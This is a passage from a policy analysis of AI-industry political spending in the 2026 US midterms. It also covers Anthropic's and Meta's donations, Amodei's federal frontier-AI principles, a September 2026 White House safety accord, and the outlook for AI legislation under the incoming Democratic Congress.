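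This contest is awkward for critics who think developers welcome catastrophic-risk laws as a distraction from present harm, because Leading the Future spent heavily against a politician known for such a law. It is also awkward for OpenAI, which later counted the RAISE Act among the laws it wanted to write into federal law, even as its president, Brockman, was funding a campaign against the act's sponsor. Brockman gave his own money, but OpenAI cannot expect other legislators to ignore his spending.

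After the primaries, the two networks spent more cautiously. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million and that most of their spending in competitive races backed losing candidates.

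Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though it had its own losses, including Bores. Most Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost, but Republicans did badly nearly everywhere, so these defeats are weak evidence of how voters saw AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought pro-safety groups had done well but concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local contests. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

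Anthropic gave millions of dollars to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the Public First committees, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. The condition means that Anthropic's money did not directly pay for advertisements supporting Bores, though it could have freed other donors' money for that purpose. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it said the group would oppose preempting state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. It also listed biological weapons and cyberattacks as the most immediate high risks to regulate. Opposing preemption would also protect state laws on present harms, but Anthropic did not make those harms a priority.

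Meta funded its own groups, including the American Technology Excellence Project, and concentrated on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on them. That figure is only a plan, and the $79 million total covers only congressional races, so neither shows what Meta's groups spent or how their candidates did. Meta's choice of races still matters because state legislatures have written most of the new rules on chatbots and discrimination. Meta has many teenage users, so it has much to lose from chatbot laws. But the same legislators vote on catastrophic-risk bills, so the choice is equally consistent with a general dislike of state regulation.

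### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out principles for federal legislation on frontier AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. None is about discrimination, chatbot injuries or copyright.

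The omission of present harms from Amodei's proposal is weak evidence for the criticism that Anthropic cares only about catastrophes. He was writing about how fast companies should build more powerful models, and a proposal on that subject need not cover hiring software. Leaving present harms out of a federal law does no damage if state laws on them remain in force. The omission would matter much more if Anthropic asked Congress to combine the proposal's principles with a broad override of state law.

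The speed limit in Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic, which is one of the leading AI developers. In an earlier essay that year, Amodei admitted that the milder policies Anthropic had supported, such as transparency laws, were "not enough". But all five principles concern what happens before a catastrophe. Neither they nor Anthropic's record in Illinois shows whether the company would accept a new right for injured families to sue.

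The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is less demanding of companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord, but Microsoft did not.

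Internal controls could cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm as well as one that helps make a weapon, but the government's first steps suggest a narrower purpose. The task force overseeing the work, led by the Director of National Intelligence, first commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. It has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The accord gives an injured person no new claim and creates no specific duty on discrimination or copyright. Signing it is therefore not evidence that a company accepts responsibility for present harm, but the accord is voluntary and leaves state laws in place.

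### Before the new Congress

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A year earlier, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to pass preemption over a filibuster. In the new Congress, Democrats will need four Republican senators to pass their own AI bills over a filibuster, and President Trump would still have to sign them. A ban on state AI laws like the one proposed in 2025 has little chance in the new Congress.

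Its replacement is unsettled. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide because very different kinds of Democrats won. Hashim thinks that a bill with tough safety standards and narrower preemption could pass in early 2027, and that strict liability for developers may be open for discussion.

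States may act first. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those attorneys general could bring consumer-protection cases like the ones eight states filed against OpenAI in October. In California, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommends powers to limit AI that improves itself and to order emergency shutdowns. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations from January.

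Developers will soon have to take a position on a federal floor, which would set a national minimum but let state laws keep differing. A company that objects only to fragmentation could reasonably oppose a floor, but it should then propose a single standard strong enough to replace the states' present-harm laws. Endorsements will be harder to interpret than they were in 2025. Hashim expects AI companies to soften their opposition to avoid upsetting the new Congress, and under both readings a company will be more agreeable to legislators who can regulate it anyway.
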